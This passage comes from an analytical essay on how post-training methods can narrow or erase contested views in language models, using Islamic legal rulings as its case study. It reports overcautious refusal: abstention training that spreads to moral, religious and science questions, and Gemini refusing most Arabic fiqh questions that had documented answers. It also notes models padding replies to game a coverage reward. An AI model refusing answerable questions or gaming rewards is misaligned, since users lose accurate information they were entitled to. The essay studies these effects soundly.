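This doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and practice on one may help directly with the other. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in a replication on Pew Research Center survey questions, where the sides were the majority positions of two groups, such as atheists and Protestants. One-sided training reduced steerability on religious questions from 42% to 32% but raised recognition from 14% to 19%. The religious test had only 50 questions, so each was worth two percentage points, but the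 larger political test showed the same pattern. Recognition training still helped on both tests.

The multiple-choice results also overstate how much an ordinary user would lose. When the team told the SFT models to argue for the side they had been trained against, free-form replies averaged 5.12, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of the midpoint. Some of these models could argue in prose for an answer they almost never chose from a list. With RLHF, the drop in free-form scores depended more on how long training lasted than on the strength of the reward pressure.

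Another weakness of the multiple-choice test is that it compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, and some trained models gave very little probability to either. This does not fully explain the collapse in steerability, because steerability was 0.9% or lower in the six SFT models that still put at least 80% of their probability on the two letters.

### Varied wording and varied positions

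Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. The Think branch writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct branch answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check that a mathematics answer is right. A third branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the starting model. The researchers collected 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the starting model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

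| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

On average, most of the loss of diversity came before the verifiable-reward stage, which is evidence against the idea that any reward for correctness makes a model's replies uniform. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the starting model's diversity in the Instruct branch. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a reward that concentrates the model on the dominant correct strategy. Rewarding a single reference answer to a contested question might have a similar effect, but Olmo's verifiable rewards did not target such questions.

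Some of the lost diversity was incorrect answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone. Mistakes are harder to separate out in answers about the funeral prayer, because someone first has to decide which positions are legitimate.

Replies can also become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. The trained Olmo models used at least as many different word sequences as the starting model, but the meanings of their replies converged. Neither measure counts the positions taken, because replies can phrase "not prescribed" in many ways and still take the same position. The opposite position, "prescribed", also uses nearly the same words.

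Contradiction between replies is a closer measure of whether a model has narrowed to one view. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversies, the Think branch lost 78% of its diversity in meaning, but its replies still tended to contradict one another, unlike the Instruct branch's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several real positions or just incoherence.

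*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from five leading models with human essays in 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The newspaper invited its contributors and may have chosen them partly because they disagreed, so the human figure is probably higher than it would be for randomly chosen members of the public.

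The models' essays still took both sides. In debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of them supported the proposition and 34.5% opposed it, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% for the human writers. These totals combine many debates, so the models could still have agreed with one another within each debate. The models also took strong stances less often than the human writers, which does not fit the claim that models bluntly state one view as fact.

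### What a default in a finished model can show

The *IslamicMMLU* team gave 26 models available in early 2026 its 800 questions with one correct option per school. The questions were in Arabic, and the models had to reply with a single letter from A to D. There was no common default:

- Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools almost equally.
- GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time.
- Models specialized in Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi school, at 32 to 33%.

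More accurate models tended to be more balanced, with a correlation of −0.38 between accuracy and the size of the bias.

The reported statistics conflict. *IslamicMMLU* states that only Claude Opus 4.5 departed significantly from an even split after a correction for testing 26 models, with a chi-squared value of 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer to 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared value must be at least 48, which is far more significant. Unless most of GPT-5.1's replies were unusable, one of these figures is wrong. The defaults of individual models are therefore uncertain.

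Favoring one school is also different from favoring the majority ruling. One question asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi school considers the marriage valid and the other three do not, so a model that always gave the majority ruling would never choose the Hanafi answer here. On other questions, a different school might be the one that disagrees. If each school were the exception equally often, a model could always give the majority ruling, pick at random among the three schools that share it, and choose each school 25% of the time overall. An even split like Gemini 3 Flash's could therefore come from a model that always gives the majority view. The test also has no option for reporting all four views or declining to answer.

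Even a clear preference for one school would not show what caused it. *IslamicMMLU* suggests that the Arabic models' Hanafi preference may come from training text from the Gulf, on the assumption that the Hanafi school is predominant there. This explanation is doubtful, because the Hanbali and Maliki schools have been more prominent in most Gulf states. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web as a whole has more Hanafi material, which is more plausible. If they are right, a model could acquire the preference while learning to predict text, before any grader scored its answers.

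Fine-tuning data are another possible cause. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 value-laden questions at intervals during training and classified the replies as supporting, neutral or opposing. They trained the same Llama model on two datasets, neither built to teach a view on immigration, and tested it on that topic. Training on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share by 38 percentage points, and the shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of task instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supporting share by 15 points.

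Later training on human preferences usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They explain that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets tend to take similar stances, so a model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built pairs of replies that clearly differed in values, the same methods could change a model's stance. A factuality grader that passes "not prescribed" and fails "prescribed" would create that kind of difference.

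A finished model that says "not prescribed" could have learned that answer from web text, example conversations, human preferences or a factuality grader, and the answer would look the same in every case. Only a before-and-after comparison with a control run could separate these causes.

### When a narrow default is useful

A developer might accept all this and still prefer a model that gives one view unless the user asks for another. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* makes the similar point that an assistant can suggest a dish with animal products by default, as long as it changes the suggestion once it learns the user is vegan. Someone in Malaysia who asks about the absent funeral prayer may just want the Shafi'i ruling that the Federal Territories Mufti Office follows. An account of four schools would be longer and less useful to them.

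The experiments suggest that a model can have a narrow default and still be largely steerable. With DPO at the weakest reward pressure, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time by default but remained steerable on more than 80% of questions. In most runs, recognition training also restored access to the other side without removing the default. A developer could therefore keep a default and separately test whether the model can still give each of the other views.

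This defence works best for users who already know that other views exist. A user who has never heard that the schools disagree has no reason to ask about the Shafi'i school after reading "The funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed." "According to the Hanafi school, it is not prescribed" also gives only one view and is almost as short, but the user learns whose ruling it is.

A general request for other views may still miss the rarer ones. When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced only about half of the human writers' distinct main arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person. A user who asks for the Shafi'i school's ruling by name may get it, but one who asks only "What else do people think?" is more likely to miss the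 rarer views.

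## How training to say "I don't know" spreads to religious and ethical questions

Training can also remove views from a model's replies by teaching it to stop answering. Developers often pair some training questions with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model to give that reply. The model may then refuse to discuss the funeral prayer, depending on which questions developers paired with "I don't know" and how far the refusals spread to other questions.

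### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

One common method, R-Tuning, chooses the questions by testing the model. Wei and colleagues implemented it as a baseline for TruthRL in three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the 256 answers is correct, treat the question as outside the model's knowledge and replace its reference answer with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting set of answers.

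For the year of a battle, 256 failures are good evidence that the model lacks the fact. But "correct" here means that an answer matched the reference. Suppose a developer takes the references from a Shafi'i manual, so the reference answer for the funeral-prayer question is "prescribed". What the model learns then depends on what it already says:

- A model that says "not prescribed" every time never matches the reference. Fine-tuning teaches it to say "I don't know", even though it was giving the Hanafi and Maliki ruling.
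- A model that alternates between the two rulings often matches. The question keeps its reference, and fine-tuning teaches the model to state the Shafi'i view as fact.
- A model that always reports all four schools' positions may never match either, because a strict grader can mark such a report wrong. Fine-tuning would then replace an accurate answer with "I don't know".

In no case does the model learn to attribute the views to their holders.

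A question is likely to be relabelled only if the model almost never gives the reference answer. If a share *q* of the model's answers match the reference, the chance that none of 256 answers matches is (1 − *q*)²⁵⁶. This is about 77% when *q* is 0.1%, 8% when *q* is 1% and below 1% when *q* is 2%. If the reference is the Shafi'i ruling and the model gives it even once in 50 attempts, the question will therefore almost always keep its original reference. The contested questions most at risk are those on which the model always gives one view and the reference gives another. If earlier training has narrowed a model to the majority view, R-Tuning could turn some of those answers into refusals. This is an inference from the procedure, since Wei and colleagues used only factual questions.

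Their results show how much a model can lose even on those. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG and gave it the same four factual tests as the TruthRL models, without retrieved documents. The table compares the model when only prompted with the same model after R-Tuning.

| Test set | Correct | Wrong | Implied abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 30.6% → 14.5% | 48.1% → 21.9% | 21.3% → 63.6% |
| NaturalQuestions | 27.7% → 11.7% | 60.1% → 12.6% | 12.2% → 75.7% |
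| HotpotQA | 24.6% → 11.7% | 60.7% → 8.4% | 14.7% → 79.9% |
| MuSiQue | 7.9% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 2.1% | 15.4% → 96.5% |
| Average | 22.7% → 9.8% | 61.4% → 11.3% | 15.9% → 78.9% |

R-Tuning removed 82% of the wrong answers and 57% of the correct ones, which raised the model's accuracy on the questions it still answered from 27% to 46%. But the ternary reward left 18.6% of answers correct at a similar error rate, so R-Tuning removed many correct answers unnecessarily.

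The refusals also spread beyond the training set. Before training, Qwen was nearly as accurate on NaturalQuestions, a set of web search queries, as on CRAG. After training only on CRAG, it abstained more often on NaturalQuestions, so question difficulty does not fully explain the increase. The pattern was weaker for Llama3.1-8B. Its average abstention rate rose from 14.8% to 46.6%, but it abstained slightly less often on NaturalQuestions than on CRAG.

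The form of the training examples matters too. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on reasoning the model had written itself, choosing reasoning that ended in "I don't know" for questions outside its knowledge. This version abstained on only 27.8% of questions on average, although they used the same test of what the model knew.

They also tried building that test into a reward. When a question was outside the model's knowledge, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other reply earned −1. If the funeral-prayer question were one of these, even an accurate account of the four schools would earn −1. The simpler ternary reward generally worked better in their experiments, so developers have little reason to choose the one with the test.

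### Moral questions labelled "should abstain"

A developer can also take refusal examples from existing collections of unanswerable questions, some of which include moral and controversial ones. Kirichenko and colleagues combined many such collections in AbstentionBench and gave each question a yes-or-no label for whether a model should abstain. Three of the sources matter here:

- MoralChoice contributes moral scenarios, and the ambiguous ones are labelled "should abstain".
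- Known Unknown Questions puts controversial questions beside unsolved scientific problems and questions about the future.
- CoCoNot is a collection of requests with which a model should not comply. It puts subjective questions beside unknown facts, incomprehensible text and tasks that a text-only model can't perform.

An ambiguous moral dilemma therefore gets the same label as "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" Nobody can answer the Olympics question yet, but a model may know the positions people take on a dilemma.

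AbstentionBench also sorts questions into six scenarios, and the funeral prayer doesn't fit neatly into either of the two closest ones. "Answer unknown" covers questions without a documented, commonly agreed-upon answer. The schools' answers are well documented, but the schools don't agree. "Subjective" covers questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience, but Ibn Battal and al-Nawawi argued from evidence about what the Prophet did. The appendix gives MoralChoice, the controversial questions and the subjective CoCoNot questions the code "S", which its key explains only as "stale". That description suits the questions about recent news, which have the same code, but examples elsewhere in the paper suggest that "S" also stands for "subjective".

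Kirichenko and colleagues did distinguish questions with several answers from questions with none. They left out a group of time-dependent questions because each typically had more than one answer, so abstaining was not the desired response. The same reasoning would exclude the funeral-prayer question, since its answer varies by school.

The "should abstain" labels do little harm in a test whose judge counts describing several perspectives as abstaining. When asked to name the most innovative living inventor, Qwen 2.5 32B replied that the choice was subjective and listed several candidates, which Kirichenko and colleagues present as a good response. The labels would do more harm if a developer reused them for training and paired every such question with "I don't know". Some of this material is already used in training, since the developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, included CoCoNot's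 training examples in their data. The effect on contested questions would depend on whether the example replies are refusals or descriptions of the disagreement.

### Evidence that models answer too readily

Finished models usually had the opposite problem in AbstentionBench, answering questions on which they should have abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured recall, the share of "should abstain" questions on which a model abstained. Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average recall, at 71%, and GPT-4o reached 69%. Models often gave definitive answers to subjective questions. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were correct according to the labels, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so the models rarely refused questions they should have answered.

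However, a model with high precision may still be refusing moral questions indiscriminately. If it replied "I can't discuss ethics" to every ambiguous scenario in MoralChoice, every refusal would count as appropriate under the labels. Its precision would fall only if it also refused scenarios with an accepted answer.

Training on checkable tasks also made models abstain less. Tülu 3 has published checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction-following. The table gives average recall at each stage.

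| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| DPO | 53% | 67% |
| Verifiable rewards | 51% | 66% |

The final drop is small in these averages, but two models fine-tuned for reasoning fell much further below the models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Their written reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they still gave a definite final answer.

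This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't always produce refusals. It is weaker evidence about factuality rewards that don't penalise "I don't know" or that favour it, such as TruthRL's ternary reward. The fall in recall may not be an improvement on contested questions, because some of the abstentions that disappeared could have been answers describing several perspectives.

### How far refusal examples spread

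A model whose refusal examples are all about trivia might still refuse moral questions if it learns a general rule such as "decline when the question seems uncertain". Studies of small models suggest that refusals can spread to other subjects, although the wording and format of the examples limit how far.

The model that Rath found choosing "Cannot be determined" on 95% of school science questions had learned to refuse from multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, in which the text gave no basis for choosing between two people. These refusal examples made up 7% of the training data, but even 1% was enough for the model to choose that option on 63% of the science questions.

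Rath also tried pairing each unanswerable question with a nearly identical one that had enough information to answer, to teach the model to tell the two apart. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the model declined almost every question of either kind. Even at 0.5%, it chose "Cannot be determined" on 39% of questions in a harder science test, up from 7%. Training on preferences for the "unknown" answer raised this to 87%.

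So refusals about stereotypes spread to science questions, where they made no sense. But when the extra option was absent, most of the models trained on single-letter refusals answered science questions about as accurately as before. Training on refusals in a mixture of formats also prevented the spread, although it did not preserve the original model's refusals.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more limited spread in free-form answers. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour, to rank fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention. One example that supported abstention was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with the reply that a fictional character's number could not be provided. An example that worked against abstention was a question about whether two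 pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with a reply that confidently compared them.

The team then replaced the replies in 2.5% of the training examples with abstentions and retrained four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Abstention rose consistently, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. It rose most on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two kinds the team had used to choose the examples, and much less on subjective questions. Accuracy and other abilities did not systematically decline.

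This suggests that developers can teach abstention on unknown facts without an equal rise in refusals on matters of opinion, but the result depends on how they choose the examples. Rewriting random examples produced relatively broader increases across the other kinds of questions. R-Tuning chooses questions based on the model's failures, so it could behave differently from either method.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, and the results were less clear. After they rewrote the examples that most supported refusal, the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Lower scores are worse, so the model had become overcautious. But its reported score on another set of harmless requests rose from 0.64 to 0.76, which suggests the opposite.

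Refusals may spread partly because a model represents different reasons for refusing in similar ways. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared refusals due to ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each reason, they built 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the part that called for abstention. For example, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. They recorded the model's internal activity on each question as a long list of numbers, then averaged these lists separately for the questions that called for abstention and the ones that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave an "abstention direction" for each reason.

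Adding a direction to the activations in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. A direction calculated from one reason for abstaining also affected abstention for the other two, while random directions had no effect. The three directions therefore share a component. If training on unknown facts strengthens this component, it could also make a model quicker to refuse for other reasons.

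However, Itai and colleagues changed the model's activity artificially and did not test whether training has this effect. Their "human values" questions were requests for harmful instructions, such as how to pick the lock on a front door, so the results provide little evidence about sincere moral questions. A developer worried about refusals on religion would still need to test the trained model on religious questions.

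### Accuracy and refusal on Islamic rulings

Atif and colleagues did test religious questions, using prompts instead of training to encourage abstention. They built FiqhQA from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the rulings of the four Sunni schools. FiqhQA has 120 questions on prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving and pilgrimage. Counting each question once per school in each of two languages gives 960 items. GPT-4o drafted the Arabic questions and answers and translated them into English, and people checked both versions.

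The models first answered all 960 items without any warning about mistakes. GPT-4o graded each answer as fully correct, partly correct or fully wrong. The table shows fully correct answers by school, and the last column shows the average share of fully wrong answers. Fanar is a small model designed for Arabic and English.

| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average correct | Average wrong |
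|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 37% | 41% | 49% | 46% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 34% | 36% | 42% | 41% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 17% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% | 26% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 23% | 28% | 29% | 28% | 24% |

Three other small models did worse, with 15 to 24% of answers fully correct in English and 6 to 9% in Arabic. Atif and colleagues describe the advantage for Hanafi rulings as specific to GPT-4o, but Gemini has a similar one in their English results. In Arabic, GPT-4o mostly lost completeness or precision. Its share of fully correct answers fell by 18 percentage points, while its share of fully wrong answers rose by only 2.

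Atif and colleagues tested abstention on 10% of the questions, 48 in each language. The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened it with jail. Gemini abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions, answered about 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong. In English, it abstained on only 20% and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o never abstained in English and got about 45% wrong. These figures are approximate, since Gemini's English results add up to 105%.

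A stricter prompt repeated the warnings and added that the user would be fined and imprisoned for errors. Gemini again abstained on 90% of the Arabic items, Fanar on 84% and GPT-4o on 38%. In English, Fanar abstained on 4% of items under the stricter prompt, down from 25% under the basic one. With 48 items, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that stern warnings are a poor way to control how often models abstain.

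Gemini refused far more Arabic questions than its error rate justified. Without a warning, only 23% of its Arabic answers were fully wrong. If the 48 items were typical of the full set, Gemini refused at least 67% of all items even though its answers would have been at least partly correct. Some of those refusals were reasonable, because a partly correct ruling can mislead. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 26% to about 9%, although the two tests graded correctness slightly differently.

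Every FiqhQA item names a school of Islamic law, so Gemini could have reported that school's position without judging which school is right. Its refusals are a clear case of a model refusing religious questions that have factual answers. But they show the effect of a prompt on one older model, and training might produce different results.

A newer test found little sign that models refuse Islamic legal questions by default. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) evaluated nine models on 718 items from 38 legal texts and seven schools, three of them Shi'i. The best model was correct on 67.65% of items and hallucinated on 21.25%. Some models were correct less than half the time, hallucinated on more than a quarter of items and abstained on less than 1%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of only two models by more than one percentage point.

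### When abstaining on religious law is justified

The strongest reason for abstaining is the harm these errors can do. *IslamicLegalBench* argues that an invented ruling or a misattributed opinion can distort how people practise their religion. Models also tend to accept false premises in questions. Six of the nine models did so in more than 40% of the items designed to test this, and the worst did so in 86.27%. A user who asks "Why does the Maliki school prescribe the absent funeral prayer?" might get a fluent explanation of a ruling the school doesn't hold.

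The juristic tradition also treats caution as a virtue. The proverb that "I don't know" is half of knowledge is about trained scholars, who know far more than their questioners. Atif and colleagues add an argument about ijtihad, a jurist's utmost effort to derive a ruling from the sources. According to a report from the Prophet, a jurist who makes a sincere effort earns a reward even if the conclusion is mistaken. A model can imitate the conclusion, but it may have no intention or effort to judge, and it is unclear who would be responsible for its mistakes.

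These arguments mainly apply to issuing new rulings or deciding what a particular person should do. Atif and colleagues distinguish a school's established rulings from fatwas, which respond to a questioner's circumstances, and FiqhQA covers only established rulings. Reading out an encyclopedia entry on the funeral prayer is not ijtihad. *IslamicLegalBench* describes the schools' different rulings as valid and says that evaluators should judge reasoning by each school's method instead of by a single correct answer.

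But a model can report the schools' positions only if it knows them. In English, GPT-4o's answers were fully wrong on 10% of Hanafi items, 23% of Maliki, 18% of Shafi'i and 15% of Hanbali. If the errors were independent, the chance of covering all four schools without a fully wrong ruling would be:

0.90 × 0.77 × 0.82 × 0.85 ≈ 0.48

About half of its four-school accounts would then contain a serious error. The errors probably aren't independent, since a topic that is hard to answer for one school may be hard for all of them. Even so, at least 23% of the accounts would contain a serious error because of the Maliki errors alone. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants full accounts of disagreement has to check that the model gets them right.

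Abstaining therefore makes sense for some questions about religious law but not others. The table lists suggested replies to several kinds of question.

| Question | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| What does the Hanafi school say about the funeral prayer for an absent person? | Give the ruling, or say "I don't know" if the model is unsure of it |
| Is the funeral prayer for an absent person prescribed? | Report the positions and who holds them |
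| Why does the Maliki school prescribe this prayer? | Correct the premise and give the school's ruling |
| My uncle died abroad and nobody prayed over him. Should our mosque hold the prayer? | Report the positions, including the view that allows the prayer in this situation, ask which school the family follows, and leave the decision to a scholar |
| What exact conditions does this legal manual set for a valid sale? | Abstain unless the model has the text |
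| Is a practice permitted if no jurist has yet discussed it? | Say that the model knows of no established ruling, and refer the user to a scholar |

A refusal can be a poor form of caution, as the question about the uncle shows. "Please ask a scholar" is sensible advice for the final decision, but it doesn't tell the family that the schools disagree or that the missing prayer could matter. Atif and colleagues similarly consider abstention insufficient for questions about financial and social transactions, and want a system to ask for the missing details.

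A model can also abstain on part of an answer. If it is confident about the rulings of three schools but unsure about the Maliki ruling, it can report the three and say it doesn't know the fourth. R-Tuning, as Wei and colleagues implemented it, can't teach this reply, because it attaches "I don't know" to the whole question.

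## Rewards and training data that preserve disagreement

A developer who wants a model to keep minority positions can change the reference answers, the reward or the instructions given to the finished model. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but apparently never with a factuality reward on contested religious questions. The closest tests used social dilemmas, everyday choices, mathematics problems and a chatbot that Muslims already use.

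### Grading who holds which view

The reference for the funeral-prayer question could list four schools with the ruling of each, instead of a single ruling. The grader would then check what a reply says about each school. One possible scoring rule is:

- +0.25 for each school whose ruling the reply reports correctly
- −0.5 for each school whose ruling it gets wrong
- 0 for a ruling with no holder named, and 0 for a refusal

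| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "The funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed." | 0 |
| "According to the Hanafi school, it is not prescribed." | +0.25 |
| All four schools' rulings, each correctly attributed | +1 |
| "I can't answer questions about religious rulings." | 0 |
| "According to the Maliki school, it is prescribed." | −0.5 |
| "All four schools agree that it is not prescribed." | −0.5 |

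The last reply gets two schools right and two wrong, so it earns 0.5 − 1.

Penalising blunt answers as well, meaning those that state a ruling without saying who holds it, could push the model towards refusing. In the earlier group of eight replies, seven state a ruling as fact and one says "I don't know". If those seven scored −0.25 and the refusal scored 0, the refusal would get an advantage of +2.65. If all eight replies score 0, the group has no effect on training. If one of the eight correctly names the school that holds its ruling and the rest score 0, that reply gets the +2.65 instead.

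The rule also favors leaving out a school the model doesn't know. If the model has probability *e* of being wrong about a school, mentioning it adds 0.25 − 0.75*e* to the score on average, which is positive when *e* is below one third. In the English test by Atif and colleagues, GPT-4o was fully wrong on 10% to 23% of items, depending on the school. If the grader accepts partly correct rulings, a four-school account would score about 0.51 on average at those rates, and the Hanafi ruling alone would score about 0.18. With a penalty of 1 per error, the cut-off falls to 20%. The model would then do best by reporting three schools and saying it doesn't know the Maliki ruling.

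These probabilities depend only on how well the model knows each school's teaching, not on whose ruling the developer recorded.

*IslamicMMLU* supports this kind of grading. It argues that marking answers correct or incorrect is insufficient for Islamic law, because a model that follows a different school from the expected one has not made an error. It has 820 questions that name a school and include other schools' rulings among the wrong options. One asks for the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer. The Shafi'i school considers it a communal obligation, the Maliki school recommends it, and the Hanbali school makes it an obligation on each individual. A reference that recorded only "obligatory" or "not obligatory" would merge the Shafi'i and Hanbali rulings.

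*IslamicMMLU* only tests finished models. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models with a reward for covering a set of positions in one reply. Each social situation in their data had at least five reference perspectives. A reply could earn up to 1.5 points for the share of references it covered, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and 0.2 for its format. A similarity program matched each perspective in the reply to at most one reference.

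The reward worked well on situations like those in training. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score for expressing the reference perspectives from 16.6 to 46.7 out of 100, even though the prompt did not ask for several views. Asking the original model for several views raised the score only to 27.2. The gain was much smaller on an adjusted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, where the trained model scored 0.359 and the original model scored 0.326 when asked for several views.

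When the reward omitted points for distinctness, replies kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to increase coverage. The score on five-perspective situations fell from 54.6 to 39.4 when one reference could match several perspectives.

This reward would not penalize false attributions. A model could invent a fifth school and lose no points, as long as the school's view differed from the others in the reply. A similarity program might also score "prescribed" and "not prescribed" as the same view. A grader for religious rulings would need to deduct points for errors as well as give credit for coverage.

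### Who chooses the recognised positions

Whoever writes the reference list decides which views the model learns to mention. *IslamicMMLU* shows how developers could build a large list. Three OpenAI models extracted rulings from al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, an encyclopedia that Al-Azhar University commissioned, and another model checked them against the text. About 85% of the extractions passed, 12% needed revision and 3% failed. The final list has 2,163 rulings on 797 topics.

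The encyclopedia covers only the four Sunni schools and omits many minority opinions within them, as well as regional variations and recent legal reasoning. A reward based on it would give no credit for correctly reporting a ruling of the Shi'i Ja'fari school, or the view, listed by Mathabah, that allows the absent funeral prayer only if nobody prayed where the person died. A model could lose these views, just as a single reference answer would make it lose the Shafi'i one.

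No list avoids this problem entirely, but a developer can publish the list with its sources and date, and have scholars from each school approve their own school's entries. Checking that each perspective is reasonable won't reveal which ones are missing, so the developer can also invite challenges from groups the list leaves out. Fu and colleagues warn that their own references, which a language model generated and people reviewed, may favour the values of majority groups.

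A tradition may also reject a view as aberrant, even if a qualified scholar once held it. The list could mark such views separately. "Some classical jurists thought that a pregnancy could last four years" is a true attributed claim, so a model shouldn't lose points for saying it when asked about legal history, only for presenting the opinion as a current option. Khan's conditions for a valid opinion offer one basis for this distinction, but people trained in the tradition have to apply them.

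Giving every position equal credit can create false balance, making a marginal view look as well supported as a common one. Equal credit is reasonable for the four schools because Sunni Muslims recognise all of them as valid. But most jurists have moved towards prohibiting smoking, so a reply that says only "some jurists prohibit it and others allow it" would mislead. "Most jurists now prohibit it" is also an attributed claim, so the reference can state how widely a view is held and the grader can deduct points for leaving that out.

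Many users will want one school's ruling instead of a list. *IslamicMMLU* points out that a follower of the Maliki school who receives Hanbali-leaning replies may adopt rulings that their own school doesn't endorse. If a user names a school, the reference answer should give only that school's ruling, and a model that reports it correctly should get full credit. Training needs both questions that name a school and questions that don't, because a model rewarded only for four-school accounts may learn to give all four rulings to someone who asked about one.

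### Separate rewards for contested questions

A developer could keep the ordinary factuality reward for most questions and use attribution grading only for contested ones, instead of changing every reference. This would require a way to identify which questions are contested.

One experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used a similar switch. A language model rated each training question from 0 to 3 on how strongly it engaged a particular value, such as deference to authority. The model's instructions were to consider whether people at opposite ends of the scale for that value would answer differently, and to ignore whether the question used the value's vocabulary. An extra reward applied to questions rated 2 or 3.

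A detector of contested normative questions could flag a question if qualified people who know the same evidence would answer it differently. This is a better test than whether the topic is religious or political, but nobody appears to have measured how accurately a model can apply it.

Even a good detector would make many mistakes, because contested questions are probably rare in factuality datasets. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training questions are contested, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

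| | Flagged as contested | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 270 | 30 |
| Settled questions | 485 | 9,215 |

The 30 missed questions keep a single reference answer, so the model loses points for stating the minority position and perhaps also for reporting all the positions. The 485 settled questions make up 64% of the flagged questions, so the model may also learn to report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

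For example, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Ansari* that ChatGPT was still telling users in mid-2025 that washing the knees was a preferred step of ablution, the washing before prayer. No Qur'anic verse, hadith or school of law mentions this step. A detector might flag a question about it as contested because schools disagree about many details of ritual. If a language model then wrote the list of positions and invented a school that recommends washing the knees, training on that reward would teach models to present the error as a respectable minority view.

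The two kinds of mistake can carry different penalties. If *q* is the probability that a question is contested, flagging it is worthwhile when *q* × (penalty for missing a contested question) is greater than (1 − *q*) × (penalty for flagging a settled one). With equal penalties, the cut-off is 50%. If the penalty for a wrong flag is ten times as large, as it might be for a question about heart attacks, the cut-off is about 91%.

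Position lists would make the detector less important, because a settled question has a list with one entry, and wrongly flagging it does no harm if that list is correct. The developer could have people check the 755 flagged questions and keep the ordinary reward for the rest, although this would not recover the 30 questions the detector missed.

### Setting how often each view appears

Two other methods leave the reference alone and try to stop training from amplifying small differences in reward. The first is stance-distribution matching, from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. The developer writes down a target for how often each view should appear, and training maximises:

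expected reward − (1/β) × drift from the starting model − (1/η) × mismatch with the target

Drift and mismatch are both KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. As before, a large β means weak pressure to stay near the starting model, while a small η means strong pressure to match the target.

At the optimum, the added penalty changes how often each view appears but leaves the relative odds of replies within a view as they would be without it. A badly written defence of the minority view therefore gains nothing on a well-written one. As β grows without limit, the share of replies that give view *s* approaches a value proportional to:

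*q*(*s*) × exp(η × *M*(*s*))

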